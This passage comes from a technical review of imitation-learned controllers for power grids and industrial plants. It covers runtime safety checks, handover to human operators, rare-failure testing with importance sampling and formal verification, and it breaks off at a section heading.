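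In GAIL, training against an adversary pushes the controller to match the whole distribution of the expert's behaviour, including the situations that behaviour leads to. This can reduce drift, but the adversary doesn't cause faults, so if the expert's log contains no outage of a given line, GAIL won't add one.

Causing the outage in the simulator would not be enough either. Let p_E be how often a pair appears in the expert's data and p_C how often the controller produces it. The best possible discriminator gives the pair a probability of

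p_E / (p_E + p_C)

of being the expert's. If the expert never experienced the outage, p_E is zero for every action the controller could take, so they all score zero. The controller learns that it should not be in that situation, but not how to get out of it.

### Does the simulated emergency resemble a real one?

Synthetic data generators can produce states that would never occur, such as full solar output at midnight. Researchers can avoid this by sampling from historical data while preserving how the quantities vary together. But Giraud and colleagues note that such methods generalise poorly to states outside the historical record, which are the states augmentation should supply.

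The simulator may also be wrong, especially in extreme states. Tran and colleagues explain that ordinary power-flow solvers fail near voltage collapse, even though a solution still exists. They used a method that can follow the solution closer to the limit, but still had to discard the cases where it failed. Mai and colleagues give such cases a fixed high severity, and Grid2Op ends the run. The controller can't learn what to do from any of these choices. If a grid could still have been saved, treating it as lost removes the kind of demonstration that is missing.

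Many simulators also skip the seconds after a fault and calculate only the state the grid settles into. Giraud and colleagues point out that a state can be within every line and voltage limit and still be unstable. An expert that checks only the limits may recommend an action that starts a growing oscillation, and the controller will copy it.

Engineers can partly protect against such errors by varying whatever they are unsure about during training. Kuutti and colleagues varied road grip while training their opponents, and grid engineers could do the same with relay settings or how demand responds to low voltage. A controller that works across the whole range does not depend on one exact value. Varying the values doesn't help if the simulator leaves out an effect. It also makes sense to train on a fast approximate simulator and test on a more detailed one, as Kuutti and colleagues did.

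The most direct way to check a simulator is to replay real disturbances. Engineers can start it from the last snapshot before a fault, apply the same fault and the operators' actual actions, and compare the result with the measurements. Severe disturbances are rare, so there will be few to replay, but the check can include emergencies that operators handled badly. These are poor demonstrations, but their measurements still show how the lines, generators and relays behaved under stress.

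## Can checks during operation catch a wrong action in an unfamiliar state?

A runtime check tests a controller's proposed action before the controller carries it out, and can block or replace that action. Such checks catch many wrong actions in simulated emergencies, but they depend on a correct model, correct measurements or someone able to take over. A serious fault can make the model or measurements wrong, or leave no one able to take over. The last resort is usually a human operator, who gets less practice as the automation improves.

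### Simulating the action first

The simplest check is to simulate the proposed action and block it if the result looks bad. The hybrid grid controllers described earlier succeeded partly because they used such a check.

On the 14-substation grid, simulating one action took about 10 milliseconds. Checking ten candidate actions against the N-1 criterion on a grid with 186 lines would take 1,860 simulations, or about 19 seconds at the same speed. The actual time would be longer because larger grids are slower to simulate. Operators have minutes to relieve an overheating line, so this delay is acceptable in that case.

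Looking only one step ahead can miss an action that starts a cascade later. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained a graph network to predict the next five steps instead:

1. They disconnected one or two lines in Grid2Op and saved the state that followed.
2. They replayed each of 2,860 such states under eight actions on average, including doing nothing, changing generation and reconnecting a line. Demand and everything else stayed the same, so any difference in outcome came from the action.
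3. The network learned to predict the flows, line trips and blackouts that followed each action.
4. In operation, the controller ranks the available actions. It puts those without a predicted blackout first, then those without a predicted cascade, then those with the lowest line loading. It takes the best one, observes the new state and repeats the process.

They compared the network with a planner that ranked the same actions using the real simulator:

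| Result over 90 test episodes | Doing nothing | Learned predictor | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Cascades | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Actions per episode | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The predictor's 12.2% represents 11 blackouts. In five of them, the grid collapsed during the initial outage, before any controller could act. The predictor caused no blackouts in the 42 episodes that would have ended safely without it.

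However, the network was better at ranking actions than at judging whether they were safe. In one episode, a line was at 180% of its limit. The network predicted that the highest loading would be 177% if the controller did nothing and 173% if it reconnected line 17. The controller reconnected line 17, and the highest loading fell to 87%. A check that blocks every action with a predicted overload would have blocked the action that saved the grid. Ranking has the opposite weakness, because some action always ranks first, even when every option is bad.

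Liu and Tian did not test operating conditions that differ from the training data. Their predictor is also a learned model, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar states as the controller it is supposed to check. A physical simulator doesn't need examples of a fault, but its description of the grid must be correct. If the data show a closed breaker as open, the simulator computes power flows for the wrong grid layout.

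### Building stability into the controller

Some decisions leave no time for a simulation. When demand suddenly jumps in a microgrid (a small local grid), the frequency can fall below its limit within seconds. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore moved the check into training in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*.

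The microgrid has diesel generators and wind turbines. A turbine can briefly supply extra power by drawing on the energy of its spinning rotor. The expert is an optimiser that receives the exact size of the disturbance and computes the least support that keeps the frequency above its limit. The network learns to copy the expert from four local measurements, without receiving the size of the disturbance.

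Let x be the system's deviation from balance and u the controller's action. After the disturbance, a simplified model of the microgrid gives the next deviation as Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. Kamal and colleagues measure the size of the deviation with a Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx, which works like the energy of a swinging pendulum. The system is stable if V falls at every step:

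(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx < 0 for every x other than zero

Nobody can test the inequality at every state x, and the network's action u is a complicated function of x. The network's only nonlinear parts are its activation functions, and each one stays between two straight lines through zero. If the inequality holds for every choice of functions between those lines, it holds for the network. This gives a condition on matrices that standard software can solve. Training alternates between copying the expert and meeting that condition.

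For example, suppose a deviation x grows to 1.1x at each step without control, and the controller subtracts between 0.2x and 2x. The next deviation then lies between 0.9x and −0.9x, so it shrinks whichever amount in the allowed range the controller subtracts. But if a fault raises the growth factor to 1.35, this proof no longer applies because it assumes a factor of 1.1. A controller that subtracts 0.2x now leaves 1.15x, and the deviation grows.

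In a test with a simpler, linear controller, the frequency settled only with the constraint. Without it, the controller copied the expert well enough to keep the frequency above the limit at first, but the frequency then became unstable.

Kamal and colleagues then tested the neural network in a detailed simulation with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. Without the controller, a sudden shortfall of 0.75 megawatts pulled the frequency down to about 59.35 hertz, below the limit of 59.5. With the controller, the frequency stopped falling at about 59.5. Two controllers at different places in the microgrid also worked together without communicating.

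A stable system returns to balance, but its frequency can still fall below 59.5 hertz on the way. The network learned to respect that limit only by imitation, and in the simplified model the frequency sometimes dipped slightly below it. Kamal and colleagues point out that such brief dips usually don't trigger load shedding, and that engineers could train the network with a stricter limit.

The proof also leaves out the network's bias terms, the constants added inside it. Without them, the network would output exactly zero when nothing is wrong. Kamal and colleagues report that their network doesn't, and they added a rule that sets small outputs to zero. The controller they tested may therefore differ slightly from the one the proof covers. As with approximate MPC, the proof assumes that the equipment matches the model. The tests varied the size of the shortfall, but a broken governor on a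 diesel generator would change A itself.

### Stopping in an unfamiliar state

A controller can also stop when it reaches a state that its training doesn't cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) detects such states by training several networks to reproduce the expert's recorded actions and checking whether they disagree. For example, if a line trips that never tripped in the recordings, one network might split a substation while another does nothing. The recordings don't show which action is right, so the controller should hand over control.

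The SeqRejectron method runs one network and stops as soon as any of a small group of other networks, called validators, would act differently. The controller has to balance two competing requirements. It should rarely stop in the conditions it trained on, and in new conditions it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

The method chooses validators using recordings of the expert in the new conditions, which need to include only the states, not the actions. It looks for a group that rarely stops later than it should, whichever candidate network matches the expert. If the group is allowed to stop too late in a fraction ρ of the recordings, 1/ρ validators are enough, so allowing 5% requires at most 20. Goel and colleagues' full algorithm combines several such groups to make the result more reliable.

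With 550 candidate controllers and 95% confidence, the theorem's guarantee requires about 90,000 recorded runs with actions and nearly 900,000 without to keep both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost below 5%. If each run is a day, no control room has records that long. The practical version used only 30 demonstrations, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Goel and colleagues tested that version on five simulated tasks. When the controller stopped, an expert took over. The last column shows how much of the gap between the controller and the expert this closed in the new conditions:

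| Task | New conditions | Episodes with a stop in familiar conditions | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | Harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway (video game) | Harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders (video game) | Harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Walking robot | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 1.6% | 51% |

The method did much worse when the change was less visible. With the robot's motors at 60% torque, or in wind, it closed only 11 to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start, it closed none, because the later states looked like those in training. In a plant, a fault that barely shows in the measurements would probably cause the same problem.

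Validators can also agree and all be wrong. In one setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, and validators trained as simple copies of the controller never triggered a stop. With the weakened robot, such copies closed 16% of the gap, while validators also trained to disagree with the controller in the new conditions closed 51%.

That extra training is hard to do for rare faults because it requires recordings of the expert during the fault. If the expert is a program, researchers who can simulate the fault can also record the program's actions and train the controller on those instead. The method therefore seems most useful for human records that contain states but not reliable actions, such as RTE's snapshots, though these also contain few emergencies.

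### Missed dangers and needless handovers

Any detector of unfamiliar states needs a threshold. Suppose a grid controller makes 105,120 decisions a year, 20 of them in states where its action would be dangerous. The table gives invented but plausible figures for three thresholds, along with the share of handovers that the operator handles well, which falls as false alarms become more common.

| Threshold | Dangerous states caught | Needless handovers | Handled well by the operator | Dangers averted |
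|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 11 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 16 | 105 | 80% | 12.8 |
| Low | 19 | 1,051 | 50% | 9.5 |

With a perfect operator, moving from the medium to the low threshold would catch three more dangers but cause 946 more needless handovers. This would be worthwhile if missing a danger were more than about 315 times as bad as a needless handover. But with the operator in the table, the low threshold averts fewer dangers than the medium one. An operator who gets three needless handovers a day will probably stop examining each one carefully.

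Goel and colleagues' theory doesn't include this effect, because it assumes an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty. The theory also sets no fixed limit on how often the controller stops in new conditions, so the controller might stop in nearly every episode after a large change. Even a perfect detector can act too late. In a variant of Space Invaders, handing over late gave a worse result than never handing over.

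### The L2RPN alarm

Marot and colleagues designed the 2021 L2RPN competition to discourage needless alarms. Controllers had to warn an imaginary operator before failing. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to three units.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. If the lead time was t minutes, the alarm scored

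100 · (1 − |35 − t| / 25)

and lost a third of that if it named the wrong one of three areas. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a blackout scored 100.

The best controller gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The best controller averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test. Some of its other alarms were probably reasonable, since it may have found a way out after raising them. Marot and colleagues attribute some of the good timing to luck. In two of the failed weeks, both controllers sent their last alarm at about the right time, but they then had no attention budget left and would probably have sent another if they could.

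The best controller's three missed warnings were all late alarms, raised only ten minutes before the blackout. Late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. A controller that looks for trouble on the present grid cannot warn of such a fault before it happens, and the grid then collapsed too quickly for a useful warning.

Simulating possible faults in advance helps an alarm warn of failures. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. For a controller that did nothing, the rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. When it also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, it gave a valid warning in 21. For an expert program that acted to relieve overloads, the same change raised the number only from 10 to 13. Better controllers solve the simple problems themselves, and the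 remaining failures are harder to predict.

The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, and nobody took over after an alarm, so the results show how often a warning came in time but not whether a person could have saved the grid with 35 minutes' notice.

### Correcting the controller's actions

A second controller can continuously correct the learned one instead of blocking its actions or handing over control. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) combines such a controller with a training method that prepares the learned controller for the errors left uncorrected.

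The second controller runs a model of the system alongside the real one. It compares the model's prediction with the measured state a hundred times a second, attributes the difference to a disturbance, and adds an opposing correction to the learned controller's command. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the real system within a distance ρ of the behaviour expected without disturbances. Training teaches the learned controller to match the expert throughout a zone of that size around the demonstrated path, and penalises actions that might lead outside the safe region.

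The distance ρ also determines the safety margin. If δ is the accepted risk of crossing a limit and n the number of limits, the planned state must stay inside each limit by

ρ / √(δ/n)

With ρ = 0.02, two limits and an accepted risk of 10%, the margin is 0.09. With an accepted risk of 1%, it is 0.28. Because these formulas must hold for the worst case, the margin for a very small accepted risk can take up most of the room to operate.

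Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly a circle of radius 0.8 without crossing two boundaries that the circle just touches. When the controller was trained without the safety penalty, the drone entered the unsafe region, even with the corrective controller keeping it close to the expert's path. With the full method, the drone left the expert's path near the boundaries and stayed out of the unsafe region.

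This method is promising for valves and generator settings, but it has no guarantee yet because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by trial instead of deriving it. The simulated disturbances also acted through the same channels as the drone's commands, so an opposite command could cancel them. A stuck valve responds to neither the original command nor the correction. The method is also unsuited to breakers, which can only be open or closed.

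### Why people lose the skill to take over

When the other checks fail, engineers usually expect a person to step in. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, mainly abnormal situations. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice.

Bainbridge gives several reasons why taking over is difficult:

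- Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an unpractised one may set it oscillating and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own action is the cause.
- Knowledge that people rarely use is hard to recall, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result.
- An operator needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no such time.
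- People can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without losing attention.
- Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Simulators help, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Operators could also control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge recommends not building the plant. Frequency control in a microgrid must handle failures that develop within seconds.

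The best automated systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who start their careers with AI agents.

Evidence from practice for this argument is limited. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds that the problems persist despite faster and more reliable technology, but it relies on published cases, so it is hard to tell how common they are. In a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, the detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this early, contested evidence,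 partly because the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

A controller trained to imitate operators also takes over the work that produced its training logs. After a few years, most new records will show the controller's actions, and retraining on those would teach it nothing new about how people respond to faults.

### Practising with a faulty controller

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that shows how a handover can fail. It happened at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steelworks, where an MPC adjusts the plant's output. An engineer miscalibrated an instrument, so a key argon reading was 2.56% below the true value. The MPC acted on this reading and drove the plant towards a nitrogen blockage.

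The operators did not recognise that the MPC was behaving strangely. They switched it off only when the blockage indicator fell to 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual control was then slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which production has to stop. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production.

Most of the checks in this section would probably have missed the error. A simulation would have started from the wrong reading, a check for unfamiliar states might not have flagged a slightly low value, and a corrective controller might have pushed the plant further in the wrong direction. An independent second measurement would have been more useful.

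Yang and colleagues built a training system that lets operators practise with an MPC that makes such mistakes. It first demonstrates the task, shares the controls with the trainee, gives advice on request and takes over if the trainee gets stuck. In the final stage it chooses at random between one normal mode and nine faulty ones, with faults including wrong targets, badly coordinated valve movements and biased measurements. The trainee must decide whether to keep trusting the controller or take over. Without the normal mode, the trainee could simply take over every time.

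In a test of the system, one novice trained with it and another trained with the plant's chief operator. Over the last six of 27 examinations, the novice who trained with the system averaged 91.7 points out of 100, and the novice who trained with the chief operator averaged 85.3. The system-trained novice also took over sooner in three tests with a faulty controller.

Even so, the quickest takeover came 114 seconds after the controller's first wrong decision, partly because the plant is slow to show the effects of a decision. The MPC controller acts every 30 seconds, so it could have made three more wrong moves by then. With only two trainees, the difference between them may reflect personal ability. All three tests used a faulty controller, so they did not measure how often either trainee would take over needlessly.

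### When the human is a script

A study of "human-AI teaming" may not involve any people. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained a controller for a small local grid under what they call human guidance. The guidance comes from a program designed to imitate an operator's reasoning:

1. It simulates the controller's proposed action and steps in if any voltage would be more than 5% from its normal value.
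2. It tries switching a capacitor bank, which raises or lowers the voltage nearby.
3. If that isn't enough, it adjusts the batteries, using the simulator to estimate how strongly each one affects the voltage.
4. If a violation remains, it tries further actions across the grid and keeps the one that helps most.

The controller learns partly by imitating these corrections. Akter and Nazaripouya then switched the guidance off and tested the controller alone for 50 simulated days. No voltage left the permitted range, though the largest deviation, 4.89%, was just inside the limit. Four other learned controllers had violations in 0.36% to 2.82% of readings.

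This is good evidence that a software expert can teach a controller to avoid voltage violations under varying demand, but not that a person could supervise the controller. The software expert answers every query immediately and doesn't get tired or lose practice, so it avoids all the problems Bainbridge described. It would also make a sensible runtime check if engineers left it switched on, but like any other simulation, it would need a correct grid model.

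Much of the evidence on handover comes from tests without human operators. L2RPN represented the operator with a formula, and Goel and colleagues used a trained program that could take over instantly. In the formaldehyde plant simulator, fewer than half of the volunteers with AI advice managed the hardest fault. If real operators did no better, more than half of those emergencies would go unresolved even with a detector that caught every dangerous state.

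## How can anyone measure performance on failures that almost never happen?

Engineers have to simulate the failures, because waiting for enough real ones could take thousands of years. They can use simulation to estimate how often a controller fails, and they can test it on faults left out of its training to see whether it handles new ones. Both methods depend on someone having thought of the right faults and modelled them correctly.

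### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a controller responds correctly to a contingency in n independent trials. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a controller with that rate gets through n trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The rule works well for n above 30.

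Showing that a controller gets fewer than one response in 1,000 wrong takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the contingency happens once every five years, collecting those trials would take 15,000 years. Pooling data from a hundred identical grids would reduce that to 150 years. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but the trials may not be independent. If engineers start them from consecutive five-minute snapshots, all 3,000 come from the same ten or eleven days and may provide little more evidence than ten or eleven independent trials.

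According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine probabilities. Suppose a controller passes 3,000 trials of each of 200 equally common contingencies. Averaging the 200 separate bounds gives an overall failure rate of up to 0.1%. Treating all 600,000 trials as one sample gives a bound of 0.0005%, which is 200 times lower. The lower figure is a fair bound on the average, but it would still hold if the controller failed 0.1% of the time in one contingency and never in the other 199.

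The rule of three gives only an upper limit. Estimating the failure rate itself takes many more trials. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number needed to estimate a failure rate μ with a relative error of ε:

N > (1 − μ) / (μ · ε²)

Estimating a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 independent trials, and estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same relative error takes about 100 billion.

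### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a simulated run x, including its weather, demand and faults, and let q(x) be its probability in the test. F(x) is 1 if the controller fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate over N runs is

μ ≈ (1/N) Σ w(x_i) · F(x_i), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

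If the test makes a run 1,000 times more likely than it is in reality, a failure in that run counts for a thousandth as much.

For example, suppose a line fails on one day in 2,000, and the controller causes a blackout on 10% of those days. The true rate is then one blackout in 20,000 days. The table compares an ordinary simulation with one that removes the line on half of all days:

| | Natural outage rate | Line out on half the days |
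|---|---|---|
| Days simulated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected days with the outage | 5 | 5,000 |
| Expected blackouts | 0.5 | 500 |
| Weight of each blackout | 1 | 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 |
| Estimated blackouts per day | 0 in 61% of tests | 500 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.00005 |

The estimate in the last column is typically off by about 4%. An ordinary simulation would need roughly ten million days to be as precise.

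The correction is only as accurate as the natural probabilities it uses, and these are least certain for the rarest faults, which need importance sampling most. The example assumes that the line fails on one day in 2,000. By the rule of three, a log of 1,000 days without that outage is compatible with a rate up to six times as high, so the true blackout rate could also be six times the estimate.

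The method also misses any failure that the test cannot produce. If the simulator never removes two lines at once, the estimate leaves out every blackout that starts that way, however many days it simulates. The estimate can also become noisy if the controller fails where nobody expected it to. In the example, a blackout on a day with the line in service has a weight of 2, so one would multiply the estimate by five. Engineers can't dismiss it as an outlier, because it may be the first sign of a common problem.

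### Searching for failures

The ideal test would produce nothing but failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. But engineers can only design such a test if they already know where the failures are. Adaptive methods learn this in rounds. The cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues build on, works roughly as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and rank them by severity, for instance by the highest line loading.
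2. Treat the worst tenth as failures for now, even if none of them ended in a blackout.
3. Change the test so that runs like these become more likely, taking their weights into account.
4. Repeat until the worst tenth are real failures, and estimate the failure rate from all the weighted runs.

If blackouts start at a loading of about 150%, the worst tenth might begin at 95% in the first round and 120% in the second. Each round gives the program a direction to search in, which counting blackouts could not do until one occurred.

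A grid can fail in several unrelated ways, and a search may find only one of them. Corso and colleagues therefore train several test distributions and combine them. Including the natural distribution also limits the noise. For example, if half the runs come from it, no run can have a weight above 2.

Many programs search for failures without estimating how likely they are, including the opponents used to train grid controllers. A search might break controller A within ten simulations but take 10,000 to break controller B. A's failure might require three particular lines to trip within an hour, while B's might require only a hot afternoon with an unusual pattern of demand. B would then cause more blackouts, although its weakness took longer to find. Developers can fix a failure without knowing its probability, so a search is often all they need, but someone deciding whether to install the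 controller needs to know how likely failures are.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that rare events are especially hard to learn from and to test when a system has many variables. They also point out that improving a system makes the problem worse, because its failures become rarer.

Their theorem concerns training. A network learns by averaging the adjustments that a batch of examples calls for. Suppose the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so only the safety-critical examples carry useful information. The ordinary examples still add noise. If a fraction 10^(−r) of the examples are safety-critical, then

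variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only the safety-critical ones

With one safety-critical example in a million, r is 6, and the variance is at least a million times larger. The theorem also assumes that the size of an adjustment does not depend on whether the example is safety-critical. Liu and Feng consider both assumptions approximately true in some tasks, especially early in training. The assumptions fit behaviour cloning less well, because a controller does learn from ordinary examples, though mostly about ordinary operation.

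Liu and Feng note in a 2022 preprint that an automated car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. Importance sampling does not always make such rare events practical to measure, because its noise can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose each of 100 steps independently has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight of a run is 1, but the average squared weight, which determines the noise, is 1.25^100, or about five billion. A handful of runs then determine the result, because almost all the others have weights near zero.

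### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this noise by changing the traffic only at dangerous moments. The surrounding cars drive naturally almost all the time, so most steps have a weight of exactly 1. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them cuts in or brakes. The researchers trained such networks only on steps in which something dangerous could happen, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of all steps.

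Researchers tested a simulated automated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane motorway. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ in the trained traffic. To correct for this difference, each crash in the trained traffic was counted as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash on average. After this weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 runs on average in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

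Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on its own latest behaviour. The trained traffic caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A test can therefore produce more failures while estimating their rate less accurately.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an accelerated test with a test of known situations. *Part II* (2026) applies both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The program passed 6 of 14 tests of known situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. In about 3,500 accelerated runs around a simulated town, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate.

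An estimate like this requires realistic simulated drivers. Liu and colleagues made them occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted how often they did so until the types of crash matched real records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.00 per million miles in five years of Michigan data. Grid engineers could calibrate the frequency of single-line outages in a similar way, but they have far fewer blackouts to match.

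The accelerated test also found failures that nobody had listed. When another car edged into a small roundabout, the program sometimes replanned its route and then froze, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position. The test of known situations is based on the assumption that a program that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, though a narrower range of cases counts as similar when the situation is harder. The roundabout failure shows how that assumption can be wrong. Liu and colleagues reported the problem, and the developers fixed it.

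The crash rate leaves out errors in seeing other road users, because the researchers gave the program the exact position of each one. The test also uses a model of human driving to predict which manoeuvres would endanger the program, so it is probably less efficient at finding mistakes that a human driver would never make.

These tests do not use the program's internal workings, so they would also suit a controller trained by imitation. None of these studies tried the equivalent on a grid, which would be to trip lines mainly when they are heavily loaded and weight the results using outage statistics.

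### Tests on faults kept out of training

A common way to test a trained network is to set aside a random 20% of the data. If the data include 1,000 states for each of ten faults, the training set will contain about 800 states for every fault. The test then measures how the network handles new states under faults it was trained on, but not how it handles a new fault. Random splitting also puts neighbouring snapshots in both the training and test sets, as in the voltage-control study from Jiangsu, so even the new states may be very similar to ones the network was trained on.

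A held-out contingency test removes every example of one fault from training and uses that fault only for testing. Engineers can repeat this for each fault. They should look at the worst result as well as the average, because nine good results can hide one fault that always causes a blackout. If two faults are nearly identical, engineers should hold out both. Otherwise, the trained network can pass by treating the test fault like the similar one it saw in training.

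Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, show how much this choice matters. Their model predicts whether a grid would stay stable if a particular short circuit happened and protection tripped a line to clear it, but it does not control the grid. They simulated 22 such faults at 11 places on a grid with 68 nodes.

Whether the grid stays stable depends on the fault as well as the state of the grid. One fault left the grid stable in 99% of simulated states, and another in only 9%. A model that has learned the first fault cannot predict the outcome of the second from the same measurements unless it also receives useful information about how the faults differ. Arowolo and colleagues therefore described each fault by its electrical distance from eight reference nodes. For new faults, they also described how tripping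 the line changes those distances.

| Fault in the test | Examples of that fault available | Balanced accuracy | Unstable cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,200 | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| New, with all others available | 10 | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| New, with no others from the same place | 10 | 80.0% | 78.2% |

Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of stable cases and the percentage of unstable cases that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The model missed about 10% of unstable cases for familiar faults and 22% for faults at a new location. Holding out a single fault is the easier test because many of the faults closely resemble another fault at the same node.

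The model had ten labelled examples of each new fault and would probably have done worse without them. But it had about 10,000 examples in total for these tests, compared with 26,400 for the familiar faults, so part of the drop may come from having less data.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, tested a controller that uses batteries to steady ten generators after a short circuit. They trained it on five faults and tested it on those and three others, with three delays before protection cleared each fault. It stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, and on the new faults it took 7 to 12 seconds on average.

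Only nine of the 24 trials involved new faults. The controller succeeded in all nine, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. If the three delays tested for each fault count as one trial, the limit rises to 63%. The new faults were the same kind of short circuit as the old ones, but in different places. The controller's inputs also depended on the grid's layout after each fault, so a deployed version would have to receive that layout correctly and quickly.

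Imitation was only the first stage of this controller's training. Its neural networks copied a simple conventional controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. The conventional controller failed in all 24 trials, so the success evidently came from the later training. Al-Refai and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because of earlier work in which networks imitated a central controller. Those networks matched it closely on recorded data, but this did not reliably help them withstand new faults.

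Testing a controller on a fault excluded from its training also measures something different from testing it on an excluded place, season or type of equipment. A controller that copes with a new line outage may still fail when a sensor sticks. Even a full set of such tests covers only faults that someone could name and simulate.

### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a chosen range. Most methods use the fact that a common type of artificial neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The output is either zero or z, so an optimiser can represent the neuron with a yes-or-no variable and some linear conditions. The optimiser then searches for the input that violates a limit the most. If it proves that even this worst input stays within the limit, so does every other input in the range.

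Suppose a city's demand d lies between 150 and 250 megawatts, and a one-neuron controller sets a local power station's output to 0.9 · max(0, d − 100). The neuron is always on in this range, so the city imports the remaining d − 0.9 · (d − 100) = 0.1d + 90 megawatts over power lines. Imports peak at 115 megawatts, when d = 250. If the lines can carry 120, this proves that the controller never overloads them in this range. But if an outage reduces their capacity to 80, the controller overloads them at every demand in the range, because imports are always at least 105.

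A network with 150 neurons of this type has up to 2^150 on/off combinations. Optimisers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues applied this approach to power grids in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). Their neural networks imitated a software expert, an optimiser that chooses the cheapest generator outputs for a given demand. The networks were small, with on the order of a hundred hidden neurons, and the grids had up to 300 nodes. The researchers calculated the largest possible violation of generator and line limits across an entire range of demand. This was up to about ten times the worst violation they found by sampling. The worst violations occurred at the edges of the demand range, and training on a wider range reduced them.

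That is a strong argument against relying on random tests alone. But as with the microgrid controller, each proof holds only for the system in the model. The proofs use a linear model of power flow that leaves out voltage, and they cover one set of connections, so engineers need a new proof for each line outage.

Liu and Feng make the same point about driving. Formal methods often assume a model of the system with limits on its unknown behaviour, and it is hard to check that those limits are wide enough when the relevant events are rare. For infrastructure, verification is probably most useful for listed faults with well-understood physics, such as the loss of one line, but it can't show that the list is complete.

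### Shadow operation

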